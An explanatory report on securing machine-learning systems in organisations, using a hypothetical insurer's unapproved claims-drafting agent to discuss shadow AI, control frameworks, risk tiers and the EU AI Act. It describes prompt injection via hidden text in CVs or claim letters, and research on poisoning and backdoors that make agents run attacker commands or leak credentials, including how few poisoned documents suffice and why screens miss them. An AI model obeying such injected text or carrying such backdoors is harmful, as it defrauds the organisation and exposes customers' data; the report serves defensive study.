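# Security controls for machine learning in organisations, and why business units go around them

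## What has to be protected in a machine learning system

Machine learning is a way of building software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The result is a model, which consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes predictive AI, which uses past data to estimate outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay, from generative AI, which produces new text or images. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are generative.

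Organisations protect these systems with controls, which are technical measures, rules and procedures meant to prevent, detect or limit security failures. The people who set, run and check the controls make up the security function. Most of the people who want AI for their own work are in business units such as claims, sales or engineering, and they often use or build it without going through the controls that apply. This is called bypass, and it seldom involves malice.

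A hypothetical insurer's claims department receives more letters than its staff can read, so two analysts download an open-weight model, an LLM whose developer has published the weights for anyone to copy. They fine-tune it (train it a little further) on several years of closed claims. The resulting assistant reads incoming claim letters, looks up the matching policy files and drafts decisions to pay or refuse. A claims handler signs off each draft, but nobody has told the security team about the assistant. Because the model chooses which files to open, the assistant is an agent, meaning software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools.

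### From collection to retirement

Standards bodies divide the life of a machine learning system into different phases. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has five phases, from design to end of life. NIST (2026), in a draft outline of controls for predictive AI, uses only training, deployment and maintenance. Six phases suit the insurer, because its raw data and its stored model files are kept in different places and face different dangers.

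| Stage | What the claims department does | Assets to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Exports closed claims with the decision on each | Claim records, decisions, notes on where each record came from |
| Training or fine-tuning | Trains the downloaded model further on those claims | Downloaded weights, training code, test data, credentials for the training machine |
| Storing the model | Saves the result on a shared drive | Fine-tuned weights, version history |
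| Deploying | Connects the model to the claims mailbox and the policy database | System prompt, application code, database credentials, policy files |
| Monitoring | Records letters, look-ups and drafts | Logs |
| Retiring | Switches the assistant off | Leftover weights, copies of data, credentials that still work |

Some of these assets are easy to overlook. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every request. Changing one sentence in it can alter every decision the assistant drafts, so ETSI recommends an audit log of changes to it. Logs must be protected too. An organisation needs them to investigate incidents, but a full log of the claims assistant would contain claimants' letters, some with medical details, and would therefore be a second copy of the organisation's most sensitive data.

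The ETSI standard also allows training data that did not come from public sources to be present only in the training and development environments, so an export of closed claims on an analyst's laptop would be a breach. When an organisation decommissions a system, the standard requires it to delete data and configuration details securely. A department that merely stops using its assistant tends to leave the database account open. The standard also requires an inventory of all assets and the connections between them, which an organisation cannot complete when a business unit has built something on its own.

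### Six attacks and when they strike

Much of the common vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy. It classifies attacks by the stage of the life cycle, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control.

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It happens during collection and training, but the damage shows only after deployment. Some poisoning degrades the model's overall performance. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues concede that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The real cases they list involve systems that kept learning from whatever data came in. Microsoft took down its Tay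 chatbot in 2016 after less than 24 hours of users' contributions, and spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's filter. The insurer puts itself in the same position if it retrains its assistant every quarter on new claims.

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still alter the inputs to a deployed model so that it misjudges them. This is called evasion, and the changes are often too slight for a person to notice. Research on evasion is heavily mathematical, but fraudsters can use simpler methods. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence and found 100 adversarial ones, in which the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

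Model extraction also happens after deployment. The attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to learn about the model's structure and weights, or to build a substitute that performs similarly. The attacker usually can't make an exact copy, but can use a good substitute to test other attacks in private. The insurer's base model is public, so only what the fine-tuning added is secret.

In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a deployed model's outputs to infer sensitive information about the records it was trained on. The classic attack produces a likeness of a typical record without revealing the original. Attackers can extract more from language models, which memorise some of their training text. Researchers have given a model the opening words of a passage and had it complete the rest with real email addresses and phone numbers. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on claims should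 therefore guard the weights about as carefully as the claims.

Prompt injection also happens at deployment, and it is the most obvious attack on the claims assistant. The attacker supplies text that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. A user may type the text directly, or a third party may hide it in a document, web page or email that the model will later read. The second form is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. A claim letter with an invisible line recommending full payment would work in the same way.

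Malicious model files enter an organisation when it obtains models from suppliers, and are then stored with the legitimate ones. Such a file may carry harmful code, or its weights may have a backdoor trained into them. Scanning can find some of the harmful code but is much less useful against backdoors, and further training does not reliably remove them. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned a model for their own purposes, and others in which they persisted through additional safety training. The two analysts therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning on their closed claims removed any backdoor from the model they downloaded.

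### How these differ from ordinary software flaws

Many of the insurer's security risks apply to any software. Someone could leak a password or leave a shared drive open to the whole company. NIST describes the security of AI systems as closely intertwined with the security of the infrastructure they run on. An organisation that neglects this infrastructure will gain little from more specialised controls.

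Machine learning systems need some specialised protection because a model learns its behaviour. An auditor who distrusts a conventional claims program can read the rule that approves payments in its code. The assistant has only weights, which organisations may be unable to audit in the way they can often audit open-source code. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. Most defences have been tested but not proven to work, and their record is poor. One team of researchers tested 13 published defences against evasion and got around all of them.

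An LLM receives the developer's instructions and the claimant's letter through a single channel, as one run of text, and predicts the next token, or fragment of a word, from all of it. This makes prompt injection harder to prevent than SQL injection, the older flaw that security staff often compare it with. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is command and which part is data, so that the database never executes the data. LLMs have no equivalent. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has authority of its own that a less privileged outsider can trick it into using. Developers can mark which text is data, or train the model to give priority to instructions, and both reduce the odds of a successful attack.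 But David C judges, from how LLMs work, that neither may ever prevent prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. Nobody has proved this, but a security plan for the claims assistant has to assume it. David C also suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Repairing a poisoned model also differs from repairing conventional software. When a vendor finds a flaw in conventional software, it issues a patch that customers install to remove the flaw. Nobody can patch a poisoned model this way, because nobody can identify the faulty weights with confidence. Researchers have restored models by pruning (removing parts of the network), retraining and fine-tuning. However, they developed most backdoor defences on image classifiers with fixed triggers, and other researchers have since built backdoors that survive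 fine-tuning. It is more reliable to return to a version that predates the poisoning, or to remove the bad records and train again.

Both remedies depend on records kept beforehand. ETSI expects organisations to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so it requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it. Unlike a developer, the insurer never held the training data for its downloaded model, so if that data was poisoned, its realistic option is to replace the model.

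### Controls and least privilege

Security staff commonly sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops a failure before it happens, a detective control reveals one that is under way or over, and a corrective control limits the damage and restores the system. At the insurer, a rule that keeps closed claims off laptops is preventive. A weekly review of drafts that recommend unusually large payments is detective. Switching back to last month's model is corrective, and requires a saved copy of that model.

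The ETSI standard contains all of these, but it makes some parts mandatory and only recommends others. Operators "shall" log system and user actions, but only "should" analyse the logs, so an organisation could meet the mandatory clause on logging with logs that nobody reads. Operators "shall" have disaster recovery plans that cover attacks on AI, and "shall" test a recovery plan for the AI system, but only "should" make sure that they can restore a known good state. The standard accepts that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls, so detection and correction have to work when prevention fails. Anyone who has to judge whether the work has been done should therefore ask about the recommended parts.

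Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. It is a preventive principle, but it also limits the damage when another control fails. NIST applies it to users, services, models and pipelines (the automated steps that train and release a model), and treats it as a duty that continues through every stage. For the claims assistant, it would mean read access only to the policy that a letter concerns, and no ability to release money. The analysts probably reused an account that can open every policy file, because that is quicker.

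David C relays a stricter version for LLMs, in which a model processing information from some party should have its privileges reduced to the level of that party. A model reading a claimant's letter could then see that claimant's policy, but could not browse other customers' files or approve the claimant's payment. This rule is attractive because it limits what the model can do even if the injection succeeds.

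### Three kinds of bypass

Shadow AI is any use of AI for work that the organisation has not approved. The Australian government's guidance, *Manage unapproved AI use*, similarly defines it as use outside an official policy or approved approach. This covers both an employee polishing an email with AI and a department running an unreviewed agent. A single rule would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second, so it helps to separate three kinds.

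The simplest way for data to leave a company is for an employee to paste it into a public tool. For example, a claims handler copies a long letter into a personal chatbot account and asks for a summary. The letter has then left the company, even though no attacker is involved and the company runs no new system. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports the NCSC's warning that a consumer service may store such information or use it to improve the service, so the organisation is likely to have less sight of it and control over it.

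Switching on an AI feature inside approved software is harder to recognise as bypass, and the person who does it may sincerely believe that the approval covers it. Suppose the security function reviewed the insurer's document system three years ago. The vendor has since added a button that summarises files, a team administrator enables it, and the system starts sending policy files to a model that nobody assessed. Under an ETSI clause that fits this case, developers and operators must address the security risks that arise whenever someone introduces or updates a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the life cycle. This is difficult when the administrator sees only a tick box and the security function may not see the change at all.

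The remaining kind is shadow deployment, which means running an unapproved model or agent in real work. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in engineering teams. Developers call a model provider through a personal or team access key and build a prototype in their own environment, which then becomes a production feature without a formal security review. The paper introduces a framework for discovering such systems, so its account is better evidence of how shadow deployment happens than of how many teams do it.

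The claims assistant is a shadow deployment, and it exposes far more than a pasted letter does. The department holds a model of uncertain origin, fine-tuned weights that may have memorised customers' details, and an account with access to the policy database. Outsiders can send the assistant text by making a claim. The only control is the handler's sign-off on each draft, and nobody has told the handler what a manipulated draft would look like.

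## Choosing controls to match the risk

Once the insurer's security team learns of the claims assistant, it has to decide what protection the assistant needs beyond a handler's signature. A workable procedure has six steps: list the system's assets, list the credible threats to them, assign a risk tier, select controls, name an owner for each control, and state what evidence would show that each control works. A risk tier groups systems that get the same controls because their failure would do similar harm. With tiers, the security team doesn't have to design new controls for every small tool and can spend its time on the few systems that could do serious damage.

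### From assets to a tier

Most of the asset list comes from the stages of the assistant's life cycle. The threat list takes more judgement, because some attacks in the research literature matter little here. Indirect prompt injection comes first, because anyone can send the assistant text by making a claim, and a dishonest claimant stands to gain money. A malicious model file is a credible threat because the analysts downloaded the model themselves. Data poisoning becomes credible if the department retrains on new claims. Model extraction can go near the bottom, since outsiders see only the final decision letters and the base model is public. Someone could more easily copy the fine-tuned weights from the shared drive or misuse the database account, neither of which requires knowledge of machine learning.

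To assign a tier, the insurer can score each system from 1 to 3 on three questions.

| Question | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the data? | Public or harmless | Internal documents, ordinary personal details | Medical or financial details | 3 |
| What can the system do? | Inform a person | Draft decisions that a person checks | Act without a check | 2 |
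| Who can supply its input? | A few known employees | Any employee | People outside the company | 3 |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because exposure determines whether an outsider can attack, while the data and the system's powers determine what the attacker gains. A program that summarises claimants' medical letters for staff scores 3, 1 and 3, and a personnel tool that drafts sickness letters for any manager scores 3, 2 and 2. Both total 7, but only the first, with its 3 for exposure, gives an outsider a way in. The insurer could reserve its top tier for systems that score 3 on exposure and 3 on either data or powers. Any other system with a 3 would go in the middle tier, and the rest in the lowest. The claims assistant would go in the top tier.

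These thresholds are a judgement, and the insurer should fix them before it scores anything, so that no department can argue its own system into a lower tier afterwards. It should also score each system as if it had no protective controls. Otherwise a well-protected system would earn a low tier, which would then justify removing the protection. The assistant's score of 2 for its powers already depends on one control, the handler's check. If handlers approve nearly every draft unread, the assistant is deciding claims in practice and should score 3.

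### What the published frameworks supply

An organisation can draw on five published sources for most of its controls, but they serve different purposes and two are still unfinished.

NIST's main catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, covers information systems in general. An overlay adapts a selection of those controls to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) is a project to write overlays for five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and developers of AI systems. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026. The name changed because an executive order of 29 September requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents issued earlier keep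 their old wording.

The overlays are behind schedule. In its January 2026 outline, NIST planned to release public drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October the project's page still had only the outline. The only overlay with any published detail covers predictive AI, and its examples are equipment maintenance and screening job applicants, so it doesn't fit the insurer's assistant, which is both generative and an agent.

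NIST also assumes that users of the overlays already run a security programme and have put in place the "moderate" baseline, its standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. It has asked for comments on that assumption and intends to revisit it. A business unit that built its own system on a shared drive will seldom meet the assumption, so it needs to put the baseline in place before using the overlays.

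NIST's other project is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first bears directly on the claims assistant. NIST organised the draft by the outcomes in its general Cybersecurity Framework. An outcome is a result to reach, such as knowing which systems the organisation runs, and leaves open how to reach it, whereas a control in SP 800-53 specifies what to do. Managers can use the profile to set priorities, but engineers will still need the SP 800-53 catalogue.

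The profile is also unfinished. NIST planned to publish the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. It received more than 1,400 comments and held three further working sessions in April and May. In November its *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the project's new name, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records what people in government, industry and academia said about the existing draft in January. According to NIST, they wanted help with implementation, especially for smaller organisations, but also asked the agency to avoid guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them useless.

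ETSI's standard, by contrast, is final. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. It contains 13 principles, each with detailed provisions, and applies to systems intended for deployment, not to those academics build only for research. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) traces the standard to two British government documents and describes a companion guide with worked cases. One case is a law firm that combines an open-access language model with confidential casework, which is close to what the claims department did. ETSI also has a companion specification for assessing whether a system conforms. The standard is the best starting checklist of the five for the insurer.

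ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set policies, assess risks, assign responsibilities and keep improving, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. Security is only one of the topics it covers. The standard suits a company whose customers or board want proof of orderly management, but it gives an engineer little help in limiting a database account's permissions.

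The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The spreadsheet lists 243 control objectives in 18 areas and indicates which party is responsible for each, such as the cloud provider, the model provider or the customer. This helps organisations that buy most of their AI agree with suppliers on who does what. Organisations still need tiers, because nobody will apply all 243 objectives to a tool that tidies up meeting notes.

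An organisation still has to choose its controls, whichever of the five it uses. NIST tells users of its overlays that they can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The insurer could sensibly use the ETSI provisions as a checklist and SP 800-53 for precise wording, and turn to the other three where a customer, a supplier or the board has a use for them.

### Adapting an ordinary control to a model

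NIST builds its overlays by mapping known attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53, setting aside the controls an organisation should already have, and adapting the rest to the use case. The January outline works through 11 controls and proposes 48 more. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that implemented only the baseline would lack them. NIST keeps the original requirement in all 11 and adds an explanation of what it means for a model. In one case, it also fills in a value that the control leaves blank.

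RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning, leaves the scanning frequency blank for each organisation to fill in. NIST proposes scanning when the system goes live, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. It also extends the scan to machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries and model files. Fine-tuning the claims assistant again would trigger a scan even if its server had not changed, but the scan would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor in the weights.

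Control CM-04 requires an organisation to analyse the effects of a change before making it. A team can often dismiss a small change to conventional software quickly because its effects are small. NIST warns that a minor configuration change can alter a model's behaviour considerably, and therefore extends the analysis to software libraries, the data pipeline and the model's behaviour. At the insurer, an analyst who updates a library would have to rerun a fixed set of test letters and compare the drafts from before and after the update, not just check that the program still starts.

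SC-07(10), an enhancement to the control on network boundaries, concerns exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. A model can leak information through the answers it gives in normal use, whereas security staff usually look for files leaving the network. NIST therefore wants organisations to protect training data, algorithms and data structures from being extracted from the deployed system. It also suggests testing whether an attacker could feed the model data that makes it reveal more, as often as the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system warrant. The insurer's testers could write claim letters that quote the opening of a real closed claim and see whether the assistant's draft continues it.

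The method has limits when the system is an LLM. For another control, SI-03(08), NIST recommends examining incoming data for system commands, much as security tools look for SQL injection. This makes sense for a predictive model that receives sensor readings or a form. But a malicious instruction in a claim letter is ordinary prose, so a filter has no reliable way to recognise it. The overlays for generative AI and agents will have to address this. Until NIST publishes them, the insurer should rely more on restricting what the assistant can access.

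### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The frameworks above are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from prohibited practices down to minimal risk, and the Act's cybersecurity requirements, in Article 15, apply only to the high-risk level. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, as it does for credit scoring and software that sorts job applications. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the European safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one.

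The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the wording, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The article does not name prompt injection, but a letter that tricks the assistant into recommending payment fits the description of an input designed to make the model err. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs. The insurer would run that risk if it retrained the assistant on decisions the assistant had drafted.

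Article 15 requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but does not define how much protection is enough. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that sentence does not mention cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) examined these provisions against research on machine learning and identified shortcomings. They read both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, which may come from an attacker or from an innocent change in the data. An operator who sees the assistant's drafts get worse may not know at first which is the cause.

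Harmonised standards are meant to settle such questions. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But the bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. ETSI says that its own standard can support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but a provider that follows it is not yet presumed to comply with them.

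These delays are one reason why the requirements themselves will apply later than 2 August 2026, the original date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the amendment, a high-risk system, such as software or a connected device, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions there.

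The claims assistant is probably outside Article 15. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance, not drafting decisions on claims. The assistant could become high-risk if the insurer also used its output to set those premiums. The insurer's lawyers should record their reasoning, because a company that builds a system for its own use can be a provider under the Act and carry a provider's duties. The assistant's legal classification does not change its security tier, because the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose and by possible harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas the insurer's tiers also reflect how easily an outsider can attack a system.

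### Ten controls for the claims assistant

The table lists a reasonable selection of controls for the top tier, and the next three sections explain how they work. The model registry in the first row is a controlled store that records each model's version, origin, tests and approval.

| Control | Main threat | Owner | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the downloaded model and scan its files before use | Malicious model file | Head of the machine learning platform | The running file's digital fingerprint matches the registry entry |
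| Keep closed claims in one approved training environment | Leak of claim records | Claims data manager | A search of laptops and shared drives finds no copies |
| Remove personal details that training does not need | Model inversion | Data protection lead | Someone outside the department checks a sample of records |
| Give the assistant its own account, limited to the policy in hand | Prompt injection | Policy database administrator | The database refuses a test request for another customer's file |
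| Deny the assistant any power to release money | Prompt injection | Head of payments | A test payment from its account fails |
| Test with hostile letters before release and after each change | Prompt injection | Security testing lead | Dated results, with a repair or a decision for each failure |
| Require a handler to check every draft | Manipulated or mistaken drafts | Head of claims | The share of planted bad drafts that handlers catch |
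| Review changes to weights, prompt and libraries | Unnoticed change in behaviour | Claims technology manager | The live version matches the last approved change |
| Log look-ups and drafts, and review unusual ones | Misuse that prevention missed | Head of security monitoring | A staged misuse raises an alert, and someone acts on it |
| Keep the previous version ready to restore | Poisoned or broken model | Head of the machine learning platform | Date and duration of the last rehearsal |

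Most of the evidence in the last column comes from trying to make the control fail. A written policy doesn't show that the control works. An access list is better evidence, but it may omit a second account that nobody remembered. If the database administrator logs in as the assistant, requests a stranger's insurance policy and is refused, the insurer has direct evidence that the control blocks that request. The fourth row is based on NIST's advice to consider a separate, unshared identity for each training pipeline, model service and monitoring agent. If the assistant and an analyst share an account, nobody can tell from the logs which of them opened a file.

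Each control's owner is someone who can change how it is carried out. The head of claims owns the handler's check because only they can give handlers the time to read drafts properly. Security staff can plant the bad drafts and report the score, but they can't reduce caseloads. If an owner cannot yet meet a control, the insurer needs a recorded exception that permits it to operate without the control for a limited time and names the person accepting the risk.

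For a middle-tier system, the insurer might keep the registry entry, the separate account, the log and the saved version, and test only before release. A lowest-tier tool might need only a line in the inventory and a company login. These reductions make scoring worth the effort. If an organisation applies all ten rows to everything, its specialists will spend their time on harmless tools while the claims assistant waits for review.

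### The objection that frameworks produce paperwork

Many security staff suspect that frameworks produce little besides documents, and the texts partly support them. Under the ETSI standard, an operator must keep logs but need not analyse them, and Article 15 relies heavily on the word "appropriate". An ISO certificate covers only the scope that the organisation declares. The insurer could pass an audit of its AI management while the claims assistant ran unnoticed on a shared drive, because the auditor would work from an inventory that omitted it.

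A fair test of a framework would compare incidents at organisations that adopted it with incidents at similar ones that did not. Nobody can run that test on the NIST overlays, which are not yet final, and the ETSI standard is only a year old. The comparison would be difficult even for older frameworks. Careful and well-funded organisations are more likely to adopt one, so they might have had fewer incidents anyway. Adoption also tends to improve logging, which reveals incidents an organisation used to miss, so the count may rise even as security improves.

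It is therefore easier to justify a particular control than a whole framework. NIST links each of its 11 worked controls to numbered attacks in its taxonomy, so a reader can at least ask how the control would stop the attack, but it does not measure how often the control succeeds. An organisation can measure this for its own systems at modest cost by running the tests in the evidence column and recording failures as well as successes. An auditor or board member who wants to know whether the insurer's table describes controls that work can pick three rows and ask the owners to repeat the tests that afternoon.

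## Controlling the data that models learn from and read

The claims assistant was fine-tuned on closed claims, and it reads letters and policy files each time it drafts a decision. The insurer can stop it from reading a file by changing a permission, but after training, nobody can remove what a single closed claim contributed to the model's weights. Organisations therefore have to control training data before training starts.

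### Recording and protecting training data

The fullest official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends tracking provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. It also recommends keeping this history in a signed, append-only ledger, so that people can add entries but cannot quietly alter old ones. For each closed claim, the insurer could record which system it came from, who exported it, which handler decided it and whether anyone later reversed the decision. If the insurer paid a claim and later found it fraudulent, the model should not learn from it as an ordinary payment.

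Few people need to change this data. The claims data manager could let the analysts read it but allow only two named people to change it, neither of whom can approve their own changes. NSA also asks whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision digitally, which ties the change to that person's key.

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one letter in one claim produces a different code. The insurer can freeze each training dataset as a numbered version and store its hash in the model registry with the model trained on that version. The training program recomputes the hash before each run and stops if it doesn't match the stored one. After an incident, the insurer can also use the version numbers to look up which models were trained on a bad record.

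Hashes matter even more for public data. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. NSA estimates that controlling enough of such a dataset costs roughly $1,000, and in one case $60. A hash published with the list would expose the change. But it only shows that data has not changed since someone computed the hash, so it can't show whether a claimant's letter was honest to begin with.

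### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, which made the attack look impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were intended to teach the model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

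With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it did not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks ended with rises above 200.

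The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the insurer does. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, and used poisoned examples to make it comply when a trigger was present. Whether this worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The figure of 250 applies only to one crude behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They also added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves, so they did not measure how hard that would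 be for an outsider.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard it is to poison training data by one route, public comments on web pages. Of the pages sampled, 3.4% had comments. In a simulation, text extraction preserved 72% of planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with preserved comments passed the filters that developers use to clean web text. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting.

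Backdoors can also survive post-training and cause harmful actions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the text poisoned (about half a million documents), the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though the researchers trained only one model at that level.

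Results for fine-tuning matter more to the insurer, and they vary widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used 161 training runs to plant a backdoor that makes an agent send out the user's credentials. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, regardless of the amount of clean data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a different attack that needed far fewer. Five poisoned examples had no effect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but on a model with 7 billion the attack succeeded 26% of the time on average. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference, such as fondness for a particular country, and found that its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. The insurer therefore can't set a number of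 bad letters below which retraining is safe.

These findings undercut the NSA's suggestion to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, which the agency published five months before Souly and colleagues' results. Extra clean data may even help the attacker by making a backdoor harder to notice without removing it. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

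Claimants write the letters, but the insurer's handlers make the decisions, so an outsider's attack would work only if handlers decided many claims with the same trigger phrase the same way. An employee who can edit recorded decisions could carry out the attack much more easily, which is a good reason to restrict that right.

### Screening the data and testing the result

The NSA recommends checking the data for anomalies before every training run. The insurer could usefully screen for odd phrases shared by unrelated claimants, near-identical letters, and decisions that contradict the policy's terms. Its fraud investigators probably run some of these checks already.

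Screening works well against crude data poisoning. When Draganov and colleagues tested it on data containing a nonsense trigger word, a word-frequency check and an LLM reviewer each caught every poisoned sample. In their own, subtler attack, they instructed one model to favour a target, had it write short answers to everyday questions, and removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Word-frequency checks and LLM reviewers flagged no more than 6% of the samples, even when the researchers told the reviewer exactly how the attack worked. However, most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned samples, so the results apply better to a purchased set of synthetic letters than to a few bad claims among thousands. The insurer should record which model wrote any synthetic training text, including old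 drafts by its own assistant.

Another defence is to have an LLM rewrite every sample before training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that this mitigates backdoors. Graf and colleagues found that it removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, and paraphrasing failed to stop Draganov and colleagues' attack. Rewriting seems to help most when the poison depends on strange wording. It is a doubtful choice for claim letters, because the LLM could change a date or injury and make the recorded decision wrong.

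Testing the finished model may also catch a backdoor, but ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on general benchmarks. Specialised scanners do better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That scanner relies on a poisoned model repeating fragments of its poisoned training data, but *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor for which only one of 512 sampled texts was related to it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on about 800 backdoored models, and none reliably found every backdoor. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that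 a model has no backdoor, and the insurer still needs an earlier dataset and model to return to.

### What a model gives away about its training data

Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each training text, which is why it can reproduce some texts word for word, especially repeated or very unusual ones. Models also tend to make more confident predictions on text they trained on, so an attacker can infer whether a particular record was in the data, which is known as membership inference. If the data consists of injury claims, learning that a person's record is in it reveals that they claimed for an injury.

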